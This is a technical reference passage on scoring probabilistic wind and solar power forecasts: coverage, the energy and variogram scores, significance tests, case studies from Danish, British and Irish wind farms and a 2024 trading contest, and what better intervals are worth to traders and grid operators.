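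Misses come in runs, which raises this figure. If ρ is again the hour-to-hour correlation of hits and misses, and each hour depends only on the one before, the chance of a day without any misses is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1(1 − ρ))²³:

| Correlation ρ | Coverage of single hours | Days with all 24 hours inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 71% |

If a forecaster issues correct intervals with a nominal level of 99.6% for each hour (1 − 0.1/24), the chance that all 24 hours fall within their intervals is at least 90%, however the hourly errors are correlated. If errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 74% wider than 90% intervals. Much of that extra width is unnecessary when misses cluster on the same days.

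*Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* measures simultaneous coverage, which is how often the whole path of output stays inside the band. Its main test uses simulated output from Texas wind farms at five-minute steps. At 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., the method finds 150 past curves that resemble the day so far and its day-ahead forecast, and uses them to predict the rest of the day. Bands built separately for each five-minute step contained close to the intended 90% of individual outputs, but contained the whole remaining path only 28 to 51% of the time.

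The study also builds bands from whole curves. It ranks the 150 curves by how central they are, keeps the most central ones and draws the band from their lowest to their highest value at each step. These bands contained the whole path on 74 to 88% of occasions, still short of 90%.

The step-by-step bands had the best interval scores, and the adjusted whole-curve bands scored only 4 to 7% worse. No single band combined a score this close to the best with the whole-curve method's much higher simultaneous coverage of 74 to 88%, because the study chose separately for each measure how many curves to keep. The bands with that coverage kept essentially all the curves. Bands that kept 90% of them were already too wide at single steps, and their interval scores were 12 to 27% worse than the best, so the bands that scored only 4 to 7% worse must have kept fewer than 90%.

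### Energy and variogram scores

Simultaneous coverage has the same weakness as hourly coverage, since a band from zero to capacity always contains the path. A band also doesn't distinguish a day when output stays near 40 MW from one when it swings from one edge to the other every hour. Forecasters can describe such differences with scenarios, each a complete possible path.

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths:

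energy score = (average distance from the scenarios to the actual path) − ½ (average distance between two scenarios)

The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared hourly differences. For a single hour, the energy score equals the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper and works across several farms as well as several hours. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, use it to train a neural network that turns separate day-ahead forecasts for several wind farms and their total into a consistent joint forecast. They calculate the score across farms for each hour, then average over the hours. Their score therefore tests whether the forecast captures how the farms vary together, but not how one hour relates to the next.

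The variogram score, which Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced in 2015, concentrates on the differences between hours. For every pair of hours h and k, it compares the actual difference in output with the typical difference in the scenarios x:

variogram score = Σ (|y_h − y_k|ᵖ − average of |x_h − x_k|ᵖ)²

The power p is often 0.5, and the evaluator can give some pairs more weight than others. To see how the two scores differ, take two consecutive hours in which the errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 MW and a correlation of 0.8. With p = 0.5 and many scenarios, various faults raise the expected scores above the ideal by these amounts:

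| Fault in the joint forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the hours as independent | 3% | 136% |
| Half the true spread in both hours | 8% | 48% |
| Double the true spread in both hours | 16% | 95% |
| Both hours 10 MW too high | 45% | 0% |

Ignoring the correlation between the two hours barely affects the energy score, but it matters to anyone who depends on their combined output. The forecaster's 90% interval for that total would contain the actual value only 78% of the time. The variogram score reveals this fault clearly, but it cannot detect that a forecast is too high by the same amount in every hour. Because it is proper but not strictly proper, it can only supplement the energy score.

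In *Recent developments in multivariate wind and solar power forecasting*, Sørensen, Nystrup and colleagues suggest analysing the user's decision to find out which properties of a forecast matter. A trader who settles each hour separately and has no storage can rely on hourly scores. A battery operator also needs a score that gets worse when the forecast misrepresents how the hours depend on each other.

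## Studies in which the metrics favour different models

Two metrics can rank the same forecasts differently because they measure different qualities. But rankings also change if an evaluator scores forecasters on different hours or stops a test too soon, so the evaluator has to rule out such faults before attributing the difference to the metrics.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Evaluators have to score every forecaster on the same hours. Suppose two equally good providers each have a mean interval score of 30 on the easier 80% of days and 80 on the rest, for an average of 40. If one of them delivers nothing on half the difficult days and the evaluator averages only the forecasts received, that provider's score improves to 35.6. In their 2019 guidelines, Möhrlen and colleagues warn that providers can easily estimate which periods will be difficult and skip them. Other providers deliver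 late and use newer data, which the guidelines describe as not that uncommon where nobody enforces the deadline.

Messner, Pinson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, recommend excluding an hour for every provider if any provider's forecast for it is missing. All providers are then scored on the same hours, but one that forecasts badly in storms can still remove those hours from the test by not submitting forecasts for them. Scoring a climatological forecast in place of each missing one would remove most of the incentive to do this.

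Solar evaluators also have to treat night hours the same way for every method. If every method correctly predicts zero at night, including those hours lowers all the mean scores by the same factor, so the ratio between any two scores does not change. Coverage does change, so two evaluators who treat the night differently can agree on which method scores better but disagree about whether that method is calibrated.

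Curtailment can favour persistence. Suppose a grid operator holds a farm at 30 MW for six hours while the wind could produce 80 MW. A weather-based forecast is wrong by 50 MW in all six hours, but one-hour-ahead persistence is wrong only when the limit starts and when it ends. If the user wants to know the available power, the evaluator should remove the curtailed hours for every method. Under the 2019 guidelines, persistence must also be calculated without the curtailed readings. Otherwise, its forecast for the first hour after the limit ends would be based on a curtailed reading of 30 MW.

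Evaluators who calculate the same metrics from the same data can get different results because they treat missing values differently, reject different readings or do the steps in a different order. Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues report in *IEA Wind Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Forecasting Solutions* that experienced evaluators are often amazed at how much the figures differ. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* links to free software for the calculations. The second edition of the guidelines, from 2022, also covers probabilistic forecasts, and work on a formal international standard began in 2023.

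### Skill scores and weak references

A skill score gives the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

skill score = (reference's score − forecast's score) / (reference's score − perfect score)

A perfect forecast scores zero on pinball loss, the interval score and the CRPS, so the skill score for each is 1 − (forecast's score / reference's score). The logarithmic score has no finite perfect value and therefore, as Messner and colleagues note, no skill score.

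A weak reference makes almost any forecast look skilful. In Somers's day-ahead test at the British wind farm Kelmarsh, LightGBM, a machine-learning model trained on pinball loss, had an interval score of 0.56, with output measured as a share of capacity. A bootstrap ensemble, which combines models fitted to resampled data, scored 0.71. Their skill depends on the reference:

| Reference | Its interval score | Skill of LightGBM | Skill of the bootstrap ensemble |
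|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.47 | 62% | 52% |
| ARIMA, an autoregressive model | 1.12 | 50% | 37% |
| Zero to full capacity in every half-hour | about 1.00 | 44% | 29% |
| Ensemble weather forecast converted to power | 0.56 | 0% | −27% |

The bootstrap ensemble halves persistence's score but is 27% worse than the converted weather forecast. Persistence is a very weak reference here, because a forecaster who knew only the farm's capacity would beat it by always issuing an interval from zero to full capacity.

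Skill can also rise with lead time while the forecast gets worse. The interval score of the converted weather forecast worsened from 0.51 at 30 minutes to 0.54 at three hours and 0.56 at 24 hours. Its skill relative to persistence rose from −31% to 33% and then 62% over the same lead times, because persistence deteriorated much faster.

When an evaluator scores all methods against the same reference over the same hours, the choice of reference doesn't affect their ranking. It can affect the ranking if the evaluator averages skill scores over several farms, because farms where the reference does badly then count for less. Differences in reference also make skill scores from different papers hard to compare.

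### Whether a difference in scores is real

Difficult weather worsens all the forecasters' scores at once, so an evaluator should test the hourly differences between two forecasters, not compare the spread of their separate scores. Let dₜ be the first forecaster's score minus the second's in hour t, d̄ the mean of these differences, and γₖ the covariance between differences k hours apart. The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 uses

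DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2 Σ γₖ) / N]

where the sum runs over all the gaps k at which the differences are noticeably correlated. If the two forecasters are equally good on average and the test is long, DM lies outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the mean difference over 1,000 hours is 1.5 and the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 20. If the hours were independent, DM would be 2.4, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If the correlation between differences k hours apart were 0.7ᵏ, DM would be only 1.0, and such a difference would occur by chance about a third of the time.

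The block bootstrap does the same job without the formula. The evaluator cuts the record of differences into blocks of, say, a week, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the old one, and calculates its mean difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means show how far chance could have moved the result. The ordinary bootstrap draws single hours instead, which breaks up the runs of errors, and Messner and colleagues warn that it can understate the uncertainty for wind power.

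They show how a short test can mislead, using public data from an Australian wind farm. They fitted the same kind of model three times, to minimise the squared error, the absolute error and the pinball loss of the 30% quantile. All the figures are in percent, with output as a share of capacity:

| Loss used for fitting | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss at 30% | Mean absolute error, first 200 hours |
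|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.46 | 14.27 | 7.27 | 12.93 |
| Absolute error | 3.46 | 13.54 | 6.61 | 13.97 |
| 30% pinball loss | 4.63 | 15.29 | 5.67 | 15.97 |

Over the full 6,789 test hours, each model came first, or tied for first, on the measure it was fitted to. The third model's poor absolute error is expected because a 30% quantile is meant to be lower than the middle of the distribution. But in the first 200 hours, the model fitted to squared error had, by chance, a lower absolute error than the model fitted to absolute error.

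In a second experiment, they simulated a live trial of a model that also used wind direction, against a benchmark without it. A test on past data had already put the improvement in mean absolute error at about 2%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good:

| Length of trial | Skill relative to the benchmark | p-value of the Diebold–Mariano test |
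|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.2% | 0.85 |
| 5 weeks | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 10 weeks | 1.5% | 0.18 |
| 15 weeks | 3.1% | 0.005 |
| 30 weeks | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| 45 weeks | 2.4% | 0.002 |

The benchmark still had the lower error in 8 of the first 30 weeks. An evaluator who tests every week and stops at the first significant result will declare a winner too often, even when the models are equally good. Evaluators should therefore fix the length of a trial in advance. The IEA guidelines recommend at least three months and ideally a year.

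### Average accuracy and ramps in Ireland

In the Irish case that Möhrlen and colleagues describe, the two forecasts came from the same provider's 75-member weather ensemble, one run on a 5 km grid and the other on a 15 km grid. The forecasts were for the output of several wind farms, 180 MW in total, 6 to 11 hours ahead, from mid-February to mid-May 2023. The 5 km forecast had the best CRPS, 10.5 MW, compared with 10.9 MW for the 15 km forecast and 20.6 MW for climatology.

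The evaluators then tested the stated probabilities of ramps with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the ramp occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better. The constant forecast always states the ramp's overall frequency in the test:

| Change in output | Constant forecast | Fine grid | Coarse grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW in 1 hour | 0.0498 | 0.0501 | 0.0459 |
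| 30 MW in 3 hours | 0.106 | 0.0892 | 0.0839 |
| 40 MW in 3 hours | 0.0592 | 0.0513 | 0.0464 |
| 60 MW in 3 hours | 0.0217 | 0.0210 | 0.0182 |

The coarse grid scored better for every kind of ramp, and for the fastest ramps the fine grid did no better than the constant forecast. The CRPS and the ramp scores can disagree because the CRPS is calculated for each hour separately, while a ramp is a change in power between hours. However, the CRPS difference is only 4%, and three months of data may not be enough to establish it.

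The evaluators combined their measures in a table that gives one point to the winner on each. With equal weights, the coarse grid won by 6 points to 3. With higher weights for average accuracy, slow growth of errors and few false alarms, the fine grid won by 9 to 7. But the table counts the Brier score twice and also counts its calibration and discrimination parts separately, so even equal weights favour the forecast that is better at ramps. A narrow win also earns as many points as a wide one. Such a table can help if the user sets the weights before seeing the results, since weights chosen afterwards can make either forecast win.

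### Quantile regression and resampling at Klim

The evaluation by Pinson and colleagues at Klim, a 21 MW Danish wind farm, is an early example of metrics favouring different prediction intervals. They had hourly measurements and point forecasts for 1 to 43 hours ahead, covering March 2001 to April 2003. They set aside three months for setting up the methods and discarded doubtful data, which left 14,685 series of forecasts.

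Two methods turned the point forecasts into distributions. Adapted resampling uses the errors of similar past forecasts, while adaptive quantile regression keeps updating its fit to each quantile. Both took the predicted power as their only input, used a separate model for each lead time and kept 300 observations in memory. Each produced nine central intervals, from 10% to 90%, bounded by 18 quantiles.

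Over all hours, both methods looked reliable. The average gap between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes below it was 0.22 percentage points for resampling and 0.08 for quantile regression. The larger errors were at the 5% and 10% quantiles, which resampling set too low and quantile regression too high. The 90% intervals for one hour ahead averaged 19% of capacity in width with both methods. Resampling was sharper in the middle of the distribution and quantile regression in the tails.

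The sum of the 18 pinball losses, as a share of capacity, was 0.65 for resampling and 0.64 for quantile regression. Because these figures are rounded, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 3% of the loss. Quantile regression was slightly ahead at all 43 lead times, but these results are not independent, because forecasts for different lead times share much of the same weather. Pinson and colleagues did not test the difference.

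For the 50% intervals, resampling appeared both more reliable and sharper in the diagrams, but quantile regression had the better proper score. Someone who maximised sharpness subject to calibration, and checked calibration only across all hours combined, would have chosen resampling.

To find out why, Pinson and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten equal classes by predicted power and checked each class separately. In the second-lowest class, where predicted power was 1.5% to 4.5% of capacity, resampling's quantiles were off by up to 16 percentage points and quantile regression's by up to 10. Resampling again put the low quantiles too close to zero, while quantile regression put them too high. Errors in other classes offset these in the overall figures. Quantile regression was more reliable in seven of the ten classes, especially those with low predicted power, and Pinson and colleagues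 attribute its better score to this.

The explanation fits most of the classes, but the 16-point errors can't account for much of the gap. When little power is expected, outcomes cluster near zero, so a large error in probability corresponds to a tiny error in megawatts. For example, a 20% quantile is off by 16 points if only 4% of outcomes fall below it. If the density of output falls exponentially from zero and the mean is 0.6 MW, that quantile is only 0.1 MW too low, which adds 0.008 MW to the expected pinball loss. If output instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 MW, the quantile is 2.7 MW too low, which adds 0.26 MW, about 30 times as much. Pinson and colleagues make a similar point, and found that the two methods' scores for the low quantiles in this class were almost the same.

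The explanation doesn't fit the class where predicted power was between 38% and 53% of capacity. There, resampling was again more reliable and sharper but scored slightly worse. Predicted power therefore can't be the only condition that hides offsetting errors. Wind direction, which neither method used directly, or differences within the class could also hide them. The gap is small enough that it may be due to chance.

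### Six forecasters at two British wind farms

Somers's study has much larger differences. It covers Kelmarsh, a 12.3 MW farm in the English Midlands, from January to December 2024, and Penmanshiel, a 28.7 MW farm in southern Scotland, from March to December 2023. The target is half-hourly output as a share of the capacity of the turbines in normal operation, excluding stopped and curtailed turbines. The results therefore concern possible output, not the metered output that a trader has to settle.

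The test imitates live forecasting at lead times of 30 minutes, three hours and 24 hours. The models learn only from outcomes already known at the time, are ready for refitting every 30 days, and receive each weather forecast six hours late, as a real user might. The six forecasters make their 90% intervals in different ways:

- persistence uses the quantiles of its own past errors;
- ARIMA issues a bell curve;
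- LightGBM fits the two ends directly with pinball loss;
- the bootstrap ensemble uses each model's errors on data left out of its fitting;
- TabPFN issues a full distribution;
- the power-curve method converts GEFS, an American weather ensemble with 31 members, into a distribution of power.

The day-ahead intervals gave these results before any adjustment, with widths and interval scores as a share of capacity:

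| Forecaster | Kelmarsh: coverage | Width | Score | Penmanshiel: coverage | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89% | 1.09 | 1.47 | 92% | 1.34 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| ARIMA | 92% | 0.90 | 1.12 | 92% | 1.01 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| LightGBM | 83% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 78% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 84% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| TabPFN | 90% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 92% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
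| GEFS power curve | 92% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 94% | 0.51 | 0.65 |

At Kelmarsh, TabPFN has the lowest coverage error, persistence the second lowest and LightGBM the highest. But LightGBM ties for the best interval score, and persistence has the worst. At Penmanshiel, LightGBM has by far the worst coverage but the best interval score. The coverage width-based criterion, where lower is better, would give LightGBM about 13 at Kelmarsh and persistence about 3 with the usual η of 50. It would therefore rank persistence higher, even though persistence's intervals are wider than the farm's whole capacity.

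Coverage and width do not measure how far misses fall outside the interval. At Kelmarsh, LightGBM and the bootstrap ensemble have nearly the same coverage and the same width, but the ensemble's score is 27% worse. Subtracting the width from the score gives the mean penalty for misses, which is 0.18 for LightGBM and 0.32 for the ensemble. Dividing this penalty by 20 and by the miss rate gives the average distance of a miss from the interval, which is about 5% of capacity for LightGBM and about 10% for the ensemble.

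The scores of LightGBM, TabPFN and the power-curve method are too close to rank with confidence. They differ by at most 0.03 at either farm, and Somers reports no test of the differences. The gap between these three and persistence is too large and consistent to be due to luck.

### Repairing the coverage

Somers then adjusted all the intervals by conformal prediction, using a single margin calculated from up to 1,000 of the latest known outcomes. Day-ahead coverage was then within about one percentage point of 90% in nearly every case. The interval score improved or stayed the same in 30 of the 36 combinations of forecaster, farm and lead time, and worsened by less than 0.3% in the other six.

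At Penmanshiel, the adjustment raised LightGBM's coverage from 78% to 90% and its width from 0.42 to 0.46, but the score stayed at 0.62. The extra width, applied in every half-hour, added as much to the score as the lower penalties removed. Small coverage errors barely affect the score, but this error was 12 points, so an ideal correction should have improved it. This correction was not ideal because it used a single margin, which raised coverage to 94% when the forecast wind was low but only to 86% when it was high, making the calm intervals wider than necessary.

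Some of the more elaborate adjustments made the intervals worse. Adaptive conformal inference widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them slightly after each hit. For LightGBM's day-ahead forecasts at Kelmarsh, its faster version and the single margin both achieved the target coverage of 90%, to the nearest percentage point. But the faster version's mean width was 0.71, compared with 0.41 for the single margin, and its score was 50% worse, at 0.83 compared with 0.55. Each miss lowers the method's working value of α by 0.045, so three in a row take it from 0.1 to below zero, which corresponds to a coverage target above 100%. A day ahead, misses come in long runs and the method receives the outcomes late, so it probably keeps widening the intervals after the difficult weather has passed.

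Somers chose the best adaptive rule for each case in hindsight. Even so, these rules beat the single margin by an average of only 3.5% at 30 minutes and 1.2% at three hours, and were 1% worse at 24 hours.

### Coverage in high winds

Grouping the day-ahead forecasts by predicted wind speed reveals errors that the overall coverage hides. At Kelmarsh, with "low" meaning below 5 metres per second and "high" 11 or more, the 90% intervals had this coverage:

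| Forecaster | Low wind | Average wind | High wind | High wind, one margin | High wind, margin for each wind group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 93% | 91% | 67% | 75% | 87% |
| ARIMA | 99% | 96% | 45% | 53% | 88% |
| LightGBM | 82% | 84% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 98% | 81% | 73% | 87% | 89% |
| TabPFN | 92% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| GEFS power curve | 97% | 91% | 90% | 93% | 90% |

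ARIMA's intervals cover only 45% of observations in high winds, but their overall coverage is 92% because they cover too many observations in the other groups. LightGBM's coverage is too low by about the same amount in every group. Widening every interval by the same margin can therefore largely correct LightGBM's intervals, but not ARIMA's, which need to be wider in high winds and narrower the rest of the time.

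The high-wind figures come from little data. ARIMA's overall coverage implies that high winds made up about 9% of the half-hours, or about 500. If hits and misses have a correlation of 0.9 from one half-hour to the next, those 500 half-hours carry about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the standard error at 90% coverage is 6 percentage points. ARIMA's 45% is still far too low, but the difference between LightGBM's 81% and TabPFN's 89% could be due to chance.

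Calculating a separate margin for each group of forecast wind speeds brought every forecaster's high-wind coverage to between 87% and 92% at the two farms. Intervals also became 2 to 4% narrower on average than with a single margin. ARIMA's score at Kelmarsh improved from 1.06 to 0.91 and the bootstrap ensemble's from 0.67 to 0.63. The scores for LightGBM and TabPFN did not improve, and the power-curve method's got slightly worse, from 0.56 to 0.57.

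Somers reports that the separate margins also cut the energy missed in high winds by over 40% compared with a single margin. That figure pools all six forecasters, and persistence and ARIMA had the most room for improvement, so a user who already has a good forecaster should expect a smaller reduction. The study still gives good reason to calibrate by forecast wind, since doing so rarely does much harm and corrects a serious fault when there is one.

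The audit by realised wind is less convincing. In 16% of the half-hours when the wind reached 11 metres per second or more, the weather model had predicted average wind. Coverage in those half-hours was only about 55%, whichever adjustment Somers used. But this audit selects half-hours by their outcome, and even correct intervals would have low coverage in them. If the forecast is 9 metres per second and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, a correct 90% interval for wind speed ends at about 11.5. That interval contains only 45% of the cases in which the wind reaches 11 or more. For a forecast of 10, the interval contains 80% of them.

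The 55% therefore doesn't show that the intervals were faulty. Somers advises generators to check coverage against realised conditions as well as forecast ones. Operators can use the realised check in planning, to see how far coverage falls when the wind exceeds its forecast. But no calibration method could bring that figure to 90% without making the intervals too wide in other hours. A better wind forecast would make such half-hours rarer.

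### What caused the disagreements

The cases establish several separate causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Where it occurred | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ignores width | Persistence at both British farms | Mean width, or the score of an interval from zero to capacity |
| Coverage ignores how far away the misses are | LightGBM and the bootstrap ensemble at Kelmarsh | The mean penalty for misses |
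| Errors in different situations cancel out | ARIMA in high winds; both methods at Klim | Coverage by forecast wind or power |
| A large error in probability is a small one in megawatts | Low predicted power at Klim | Pinball loss within the group |
| The metrics test different properties | Hourly output and ramps in Ireland; the three models in Australia | The user's own decision |
| The test is too short | The first 200 hours in Australia | A Diebold–Mariano test or block bootstrap |

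## What better intervals are worth to traders and grid operators

The quality of a forecast is how well it agrees with what happens, and its value is what a user gains by acting on it. *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* (Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis, 2006) examines how the two are related, using bids in a European electricity market. A better forecast can be worth nothing, for instance if a grid operator would have held the same reserve without it. Two users can also value the same forecast differently if a shortfall costs one of them more.

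### The best bid is a quantile

A wind farm's trader sells tomorrow's output today, before anyone knows how much there will be. Suppose the day-ahead price is £50 per MWh. If the farm produces more than the trader sold, the surplus earns only £40 per MWh. If it produces less, the trader has to buy the difference at £80. Compared with selling exactly the right amount, each surplus MWh costs £10 and each missing MWh costs £30. Call these unit costs a and b. For a bid of x and an output of y,

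cost = a(y − x) if y ≥ x

cost = b(x − y) if y < x

This is a + b times the pinball loss of the bid at level a/(a + b). Pinball loss is lowest on average at the true quantile, so the best bid satisfies

F(x) = a/(a + b)

Here a/(a + b) is 10/40, so the trader should bid the 25% quantile. The trader therefore earns the most by using the forecast with the lowest average pinball loss at that quantile.

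If the forecast behind the 90% interval of 20 to 60 MW from the start of this reference is a bell curve centred on 40 MW, its 25% quantile is 31.8 MW. Bidding 31.8 MW for one hour has an expected cost of £155, compared with £194 for bidding 40 MW. Knowing the spread as well as the centre is therefore worth £39, on expected sales of about £2,000.

If the trader doesn't know the unit costs in advance, the rule still works with their expected values, provided the costs are unrelated to the farm's output, but they often are related. When the wind falls short across a whole country, the farm is short of power just when replacement power is expensive, so the trader should bid less than the rule gives with average costs. The rule also assumes that the trader wants the highest average revenue and is too small to affect prices.

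### When the best average score picks the wrong supplier

A score averaged over many quantile levels is in effect an average over users with different cost ratios. A real user may have only one. Suppose one supplier's errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW, but the supplier states it as 6 MW. Another's errors have a standard deviation of 10.8 MW, which the supplier states correctly. If both suppliers' errors follow bell curves, two traders would compare them as follows:

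| Measure | Overconfident supplier | Calibrated supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pinball loss over nine levels, 10% to 90% | 3.21 | 3.33 |
| Hourly cost if a surplus and a shortfall each cost £25 per MWh (50% quantile) | £199 | £215 |
| Hourly cost if a surplus costs £5 and a shortfall £45 per MWh (10% quantile) | £102 | £95 |

The overconfident supplier has the better average score and is the right choice for the first trader. The second trader would lose about £7 an hour by choosing it, or about £60,000 over a year of such hours. But if the second trader can correct the stated spread, the overconfident supplier becomes the better choice, at £88 an hour. Users should therefore compare suppliers at the levels that matter to their decision, after applying any corrections they would make in practice.

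### The 2024 forecasting and trading contest

Browell and colleagues, who organised the Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition, ranked teams by forecast quality, measured as average pinball loss over nine quantile levels, and by simulated trading revenue. The teams forecast the combined output of the Hornsea 1 wind farm and about 2.4 GW of solar plants in the east of England, 3.6 GW in all, every day from 20 February to 19 May 2024. By 09:20 each day, a team had to submit the nine quantiles and a volume to sell for every half-hour of the next day. Of the 66 teams, 24 finished. The organisers filled missed days with a weak benchmark forecast, so a team had little to gain by skipping days with difficult weather.

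The table lists the top six forecasters among the ranked teams, along with Ihubex, a student team that traded much better than it forecast. Day means 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

| Team | Pinball loss (MWh) | By day | By night | Revenue (£m) | Forecasting rank | Trading rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 30.88 | 13.48 | 88.88 | 1 | 1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 30.60 | 15.74 | 88.07 | 2 | 4 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 31.93 | 17.35 | 88.29 | 3 | 2 |
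| GEB | 25.16 | 33.32 | 16.99 | 88.18 | 4 | 3 |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 33.30 | 17.38 | 87.67 | 5 | 6 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 34.93 | 16.55 | 85.71 | 6 | 13 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | – | – | 87.64 | 12 | 7 |

SVK fitted separate wind and solar models to each of three weather forecast sources, then used quantile regression to combine the quantiles from the three sources. In the team's own tests on 2023 data, adding the third source reduced the pinball loss by 8%.

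UI BUD came second, even though its forecasts were substantially too high and a user who relied on its stated probabilities would have expected too much power. Several other teams had the same bias, especially at night, when all the output is wind. Browell and colleagues suggest that the damaged export cable at Hornsea 1 may be the cause, because the training data contained no similar period of restricted output. UI BUD had the best daytime score, but its lead over SVK was under 1% and could easily be due to chance. At night its loss was 17% higher than SVK's, which accounts for SVK's overall lead.

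The ranking also depended on which months were counted. BridgeForCast was 13th after the first month but had the best score over the last two months. Another team, ProbProfit, submitted one absurd value for one quantile in a single half-hour, which raised its average loss from 29.47 MWh to 2.6 billion MWh. The mistake did not affect its bids, and the team earned £87.52m, one of the ten highest revenues.

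### How the contest turned forecasts into revenue

The quantile rule does not apply directly to the contest, because Britain settles surpluses and shortfalls at a single imbalance price. Let π_D be the day-ahead price and π_S the imbalance price. If a team's imbalance had no effect on prices,

revenue = xπ_D + (y − x)π_S = yπ_S + x(π_D − π_S)

The bid x then multiplies only the difference between the two prices, so a forecast of output would not help a team choose its bid. To maximize average revenue, the team would sell as much as possible whenever it expected the day-ahead price to be higher, and nothing otherwise.

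The organisers avoided this by assuming that each MWh of a team's surplus lowers the imbalance price by £0.07 per MWh, and that each MWh of shortfall raises it by the same amount. They estimated this figure from recent market data. Revenue can then be split into three parts:

revenue = yπ_D + (y − x)(π_S − π_D) − 0.07(y − x)²

The first part is the revenue from selling exactly what the plants produce. The second is a gain if the team has a surplus when the imbalance price is the higher one, or a shortfall when it is the lower one. The third is a penalty that grows with the square of the imbalance. On average, revenue is highest when

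bid = mean of the output forecast − (expected π_S − π_D)/0.14

If a team expects the imbalance price to be £7 above the day-ahead price, it should sell 50 MWh less than its mean forecast, which increases its expected revenue for that half-hour by £175. The best bid depends on the mean of the output distribution, which need not equal any of the nine quantiles that the contest scored.

### How closely revenue followed the scores

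Better forecasters generally earned more. Browell and colleagues fitted a straight line to revenue against pinball loss for the teams with a loss below 31 MWh, excluding one outlier. A pinball loss 1 MWh lower, an improvement of about 4%, went with £0.18m more revenue (95% interval £0.11m to £0.25m), an increase of roughly 0.2%.

The excluded outlier was LSEG Power Team, which earned about £2m less than teams with similar forecasts. Refitting the line to the published results with this team included gives a slope of −£0.16m and an interval from −£0.34m to +£0.02m, which now includes zero. Excluding the team makes sense for estimating what a better forecast is worth to a competent trader, but it leaves out a case where a good forecast earned less than similar ones. Another team, ReWind, which was unranked because it missed six submissions, earned £87.50m despite a pinball loss of 48.80 MWh,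 more than twice SVK's.

Even the slope without the outlier may overstate the value of forecasting, because teams that forecast well may also trade well. SVK, GEB and Ihubex each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their median forecast. At £0.18m per MWh, that is worth as much as cutting the pinball loss by more than 10%. GEB forecast the difference between the two prices and chose the bid with the highest expected revenue. SVK calculated the bids that would have been best in the past and trained a model to predict the best bid directly.

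A team that knew the plants' output in advance and sold exactly that amount would have earned £92.0m, only 3.5% more than SVK did. Perfect bids, which also require knowing prices in advance, would have earned £105.2m. The extra £13.2m depends on perfect knowledge of prices, so it doesn't measure how much a real trader could gain by forecasting them.

Rnt came second in trading mostly by bidding its median forecast. It used its own AI weather models, and Browell and colleagues point out that its errors may have been less correlated with the rest of the market's. If everyone overestimates the wind, the system is short of power, the imbalance price rises, and a trader who made the same mistake has to buy the missing power at that price. A trader whose errors differ avoids some of this cost. Pinball loss does not measure this advantage because it compares each forecast only with the output.

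Ranking by revenue also leaves out risk. In its worst 5% of half-hours, Ihubex lost £5,518 on average. The organisers' own team, quantopia, lost an average of £3,431 in its worst 5% and had slightly higher total revenue. Most teams that bid strategically sold more than they produced, which is expensive when the whole system is short of power.

The contest left out trading on the day of delivery. A real trader could use later forecasts to correct a poor position before delivery, which should make a better day-ahead forecast worth less than it was in the contest.

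### When revenue is a fair score

Traders want revenue, so it seems natural to rank forecasts by the revenue they produce. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) evaluates price forecasts with both trading strategies and statistical scores, on the grounds that the two have no obvious relationship.

Revenue is a proper score if the trader always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. A forecaster who believes a distribution Q then expects the most revenue from the action that is best under Q, and stating Q makes the trader take that action. This no longer holds if the trader follows a poor rule. For example, if the trader with unit costs of £10 and £30 always bids the stated median, a supplier whose pay rises with the trader's revenue expects to earn most by stating a median of 31.8 MW while believing it to be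 40 MW.

*Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) finds that a group of strategies that use price quantiles to decide when to charge and discharge a battery do not encourage honest forecasts and ignore how prices in different hours depend on one another. The paper warns against ranking forecasting models by such strategies. A simulated profit therefore measures the forecast and the trading rule together, and judging the forecast alone requires a proper score.

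### California's reserve requirements

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs electricity markets across much of the western United States. It reserves flexible power capacity to cover errors in forecasts of net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. The upward requirement is the 97.5% quantile of the error and the downward requirement is the 2.5% quantile, so the two form a central 95% interval.

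Reserve requirements follow the same logic as the trader's bid. If each MW of reserve costs c and each MW of shortage costs v, the cheapest requirement on average is the quantile at level 1 − c/v. If a shortage costs 40 times as much as reserve, this is the 97.5% quantile.

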